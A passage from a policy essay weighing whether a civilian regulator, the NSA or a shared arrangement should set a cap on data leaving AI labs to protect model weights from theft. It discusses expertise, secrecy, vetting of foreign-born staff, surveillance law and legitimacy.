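A cap could follow the same pattern. The regulator would publish the rule with the minimum copying time left blank. The NSA would supply a classified estimate of how long the best attackers can stay hidden, and labs would supply traffic data. The regulator's cleared staff would then set the minimum time and publish it with as much of the reasoning as secrecy allowed. If the rule were challenged in court, the regulator would defend it, and a judge could read the secret part in private.

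NSA experts could also join civilian inspectors. Executive Order 12333, which sets the general rules for intelligence agencies, lets them lend experts to any department if the lending agency's general counsel approves each case.

| | Civilian regulator | NSA | Shared arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the number | Regulator, with NIST | NSA | Regulator, after NSA advice |
| Main evidence | Labs' traffic data, public research | Intelligence on foreign operations | Both |
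| Public comment on a draft | Normally required | Doubtful; may depend on the legal route | Yes, except on secret evidence |
| Inspectors | Civilian staff or licensed assessors | NSA staff | Civilian staff with NSA experts |
| Cost of a breach | Fines | Lost contracts, unless Congress adds fines | Fines |
| Who hears an appeal | Federal courts | Contract tribunals or federal courts, with much evidence hidden from the lab | Federal courts, with the secret part read in private |

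The arrangement could fail if the agencies disagreed. Under their 1989 agreement, the NSA could freeze a NIST project by objecting. A law could address this with a deadline after which the regulator decides alone. The regulator could also accept advice it cannot check, as NIST did from the NSA on Dual_EC_DRBG, so it would need staff able to challenge the NSA's estimate.

### Expertise

An agency would leave the weights exposed if it misjudged attackers and slow down customers if it misjudged traffic. The NSA knows much more about attackers. But according to the post on upload limits, the cap's viability depends heavily on traffic information that only the labs have, so neither agency can choose a good cap using only its own information.

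Critics of civilian control point to CAISI's small budget and team. The NSA already has thousands of cleared staff, and can offer specialists work that no company could legally give them. Neither agency can compete with the labs on pay, because federal rules cap most specialists' salaries at about $200,000. Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell told SecureWorld it was unclear which agency had the expertise and staff to evaluate models as fast as AI was advancing.

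Money and clearances can reduce a civilian agency's disadvantage. Congress could charge the labs fees to fund their regulator, just as fees from nuclear plant owners fund most of the NRC's budget. Civilian officials can also hold security clearances, and NIST already has researchers working on AI security. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it said supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. This is a reason to review any cap regularly.

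The draft by Thiergart and colleagues suggests that experts can put much of the necessary knowledge into a public document. They built their standard on NIST's catalogue, and they acknowledge help from Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, and from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They also identify where private effort falls short. The NSA certifies stronger network encryption devices for government and its contractors, and companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as the government can. These gaps are a good reason for the NSA to help with particular problems, but a weaker reason to let it write the whole rule.

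A regulator may also find it harder than an adviser to get candid information. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that labs are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to models because it is a regulator. If the NSA could punish labs, it would have the same difficulty and might hear about fewer attacks. This is a reason to keep its threat warnings separate from enforcement.

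### Secrecy

If the government published a minimum copying time of six months, a foreign intelligence service would know how long it had to stay hidden. It might also infer how much data it could take each day without attracting attention. This is the main reason to classify the minimum copying time.

But a hardware cap works even if the thief knows its exact value, whereas a thief who knows that an alarm sounds at 50 gigabytes a day can take 49. The regulator could therefore publish the minimum time but let labs keep their alarm settings and network plans confidential. Labs could also set lower caps than the rule required, so attackers could not assume that every lab used the public minimum.

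Secrecy would make mistakes in the rule harder to find. If officials set a secret limit on data transfer speed for a one-terabyte model, and the lab then switched to a model a tenth of the size, a theft would take 90 per cent less time. Outsiders could not warn anyone because they would not know the limit. A cleared engineer at the lab might notice, but would have little reason to ask for a stricter rule. Such errors do happen. An outsider found, for example, that the Clipper chip's checksum was too short.

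Outsiders can do just as little to correct the unpublished early-access framework. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that they do not even know who may read it. By contrast, Thiergart and colleagues published their uncertainties and asked for corrections, including on whether any long-distance link can be safe from a state attacker.

### Civil liberties: vetting staff

A cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so a serious rule would also have to deal with the people who can reach the machines. Thiergart and colleagues would sort staff into five levels. Everyone would fill in a long form modelled on the government's security clearance questionnaire, and those closest to the weights would also face interviews, closer monitoring and limits on later jobs. The lab would screen them again every 13 to 18 months.

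Foreign-born researchers would bear most of the suspicion. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* reports that the June export letter applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees until 26 June. The institute, which favours closer government scrutiny of labs, says more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and "perhaps" as many as half of all researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals. The second figure would make almost all the foreign researchers Chinese, so it is better read as an upper limit than an estimate.

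Excluding such a large group would damage the labs the rule is meant to protect. Khawam and Schnabel argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) that checks based on individual risk would let labs keep recruiting the best researchers. American law also restricts discrimination by national origin and citizenship, with exceptions for some government security requirements. A lab that excluded people on its own initiative would take a legal risk that a federal rule might remove.

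The FBI handles counterintelligence inside the United States, so it is the natural agency to warn a lab about, for example, a relative's contact with a foreign intelligence officer. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that Trump told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier labs. The NSA could pass what it learns abroad to the FBI without investigating researchers itself.

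People whom the government rejects would need a way to respond. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the merits of a security clearance denial. Defence contractors' employees can get a hearing before a Pentagon administrative judge, but a lab worker whom an official quietly described as a risk might get neither a hearing nor an explanation. The Privacy Act of 1974, which lets people see and correct many federal records about themselves, covers only citizens and permanent residents.

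EPIC objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens. For a researcher on a temporary visa, the choice between a civilian agency and the NSA may matter less than whether the law gives everyone a hearing.

### Civil liberties: monitoring the network

A device that only counts outgoing bytes reveals almost nothing about customers. But a thief could hide pieces of the weights inside the model's answers to real users, as the post on upload limits explains. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want labs to look for hidden data as well as measure the flow, which could mean scanning users' conversations.

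The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, restricts the government more than private companies. A lab can usually scan its own systems for signs of theft. But if the government orders the scan, a court may treat the lab as acting for the government. The Supreme Court treated railways this way in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) when they drug-tested employees under federal rules, though it found the tests reasonable. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that people can expect privacy in emails stored by a service provider. Similar reasoning could protect conversations with an AI model. These limits apply to a civilian regulator as well as to the NSA.

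Intelligence agencies face further restrictions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires an order from a special court to intercept the communications of a person in the United States for intelligence purposes. Executive Order 12333 lets agencies collect information about "United States persons" only under procedures approved by the Attorney General. It also forbids the NSA to gather foreign intelligence to learn about the domestic activities of United States persons. "United States persons" includes most companies incorporated in the United States, so these limits cover the labs. But the president can rewrite an executive order without Congress's approval.

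Defenders of the NSA can argue that these rules make it more disciplined with private data than an ordinary regulator would be. It has long experience separating Americans' messages from foreign ones, and judges and congressional committees review parts of its work. It may also have a legal way to get a foreigner's conversations without using inspections. Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance law in 2008, let the government compel communications companies to help it target foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

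That argument depends on oversight that the people affected rarely see. From 1945 to 1975, telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, and the public learned of this only at the end. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages. A lab's customers would have the same problem if they suspected that an inspection had become a search for intelligence.

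Congress could limit this danger under any of the three arrangements. It could require labs to do their own scanning and show inspectors only byte counts and test results, and it could forbid using inspection data for other purposes. That ban would be more credible at an agency that does not collect intelligence, because its staff would have less use for the conversations.

### Legitimacy

Only Congress can decide which agency has lasting authority over the labs. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that Illinois will require safeguards for weights from 1 January 2027. A federal statute could add a minimum standard and name the official who sets it.

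Because the NSA also uses the models, it might want a copy of the weights on its own classified network. That would mean moving them out of the lab, which a cap is supposed to make difficult. The agency would then be deciding whether to exempt itself. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), former NSA official Vinh Nguyen describes the government as one of the largest customers for a technology it cannot replicate. He wants Congress to set the limits on national security uses of AI so that the executive branch does not set them alone. His argument concerns weapons and surveillance, but it applies equally to an agency that would set the labs' security rules while buying their products.

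An agency that depends on a model can make a good regulator in some respects, because it has a strong reason to stop an enemy from stealing or sabotaging the model. The Defense Department already sets security rules for its suppliers. But those suppliers chose to seek defence work, while a compulsory cap would also bind labs that had refused it.

Foreign customers would also have doubts about NSA inspectors working inside the labs' data centres. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had too little protection from American surveillance under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333. European regulators might raise the same complaint about the inspectors. Leaving enforcement to civilian regulators, as Britain mostly does, might ease that concern.

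Putting Commerce in charge would not remove foreign distrust by itself. Commerce, a civilian department, issued the June order that cut allied users off from Anthropic's models. RUSI argues that this episode gave Europeans another reason to build their own models. It also contrasts the NSA's classified threshold with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to request information and evaluate models. By that reasoning, foreign customers would care as much about whether they could read the law as about which department enforced it.

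A published standard would also help labs resist arbitrary demands. RUSI warns that without one, each lab negotiates with the government alone, and a company that officials have just labelled a security risk can hardly refuse. Under a published cap on requirements, a lab could show that it complied and ask a judge to reject any further demands.

A shared arrangement could weaken accountability if neither agency were clearly responsible for the cap. The regulator might blame a bad cap on secret NSA advice, and the NSA could reply that it had only advised. Congress could prevent this by making the regulator legally responsible for the final cap, including any part based on intelligence, and by requiring it to tell the relevant committees whenever it rejected the NSA's estimate.
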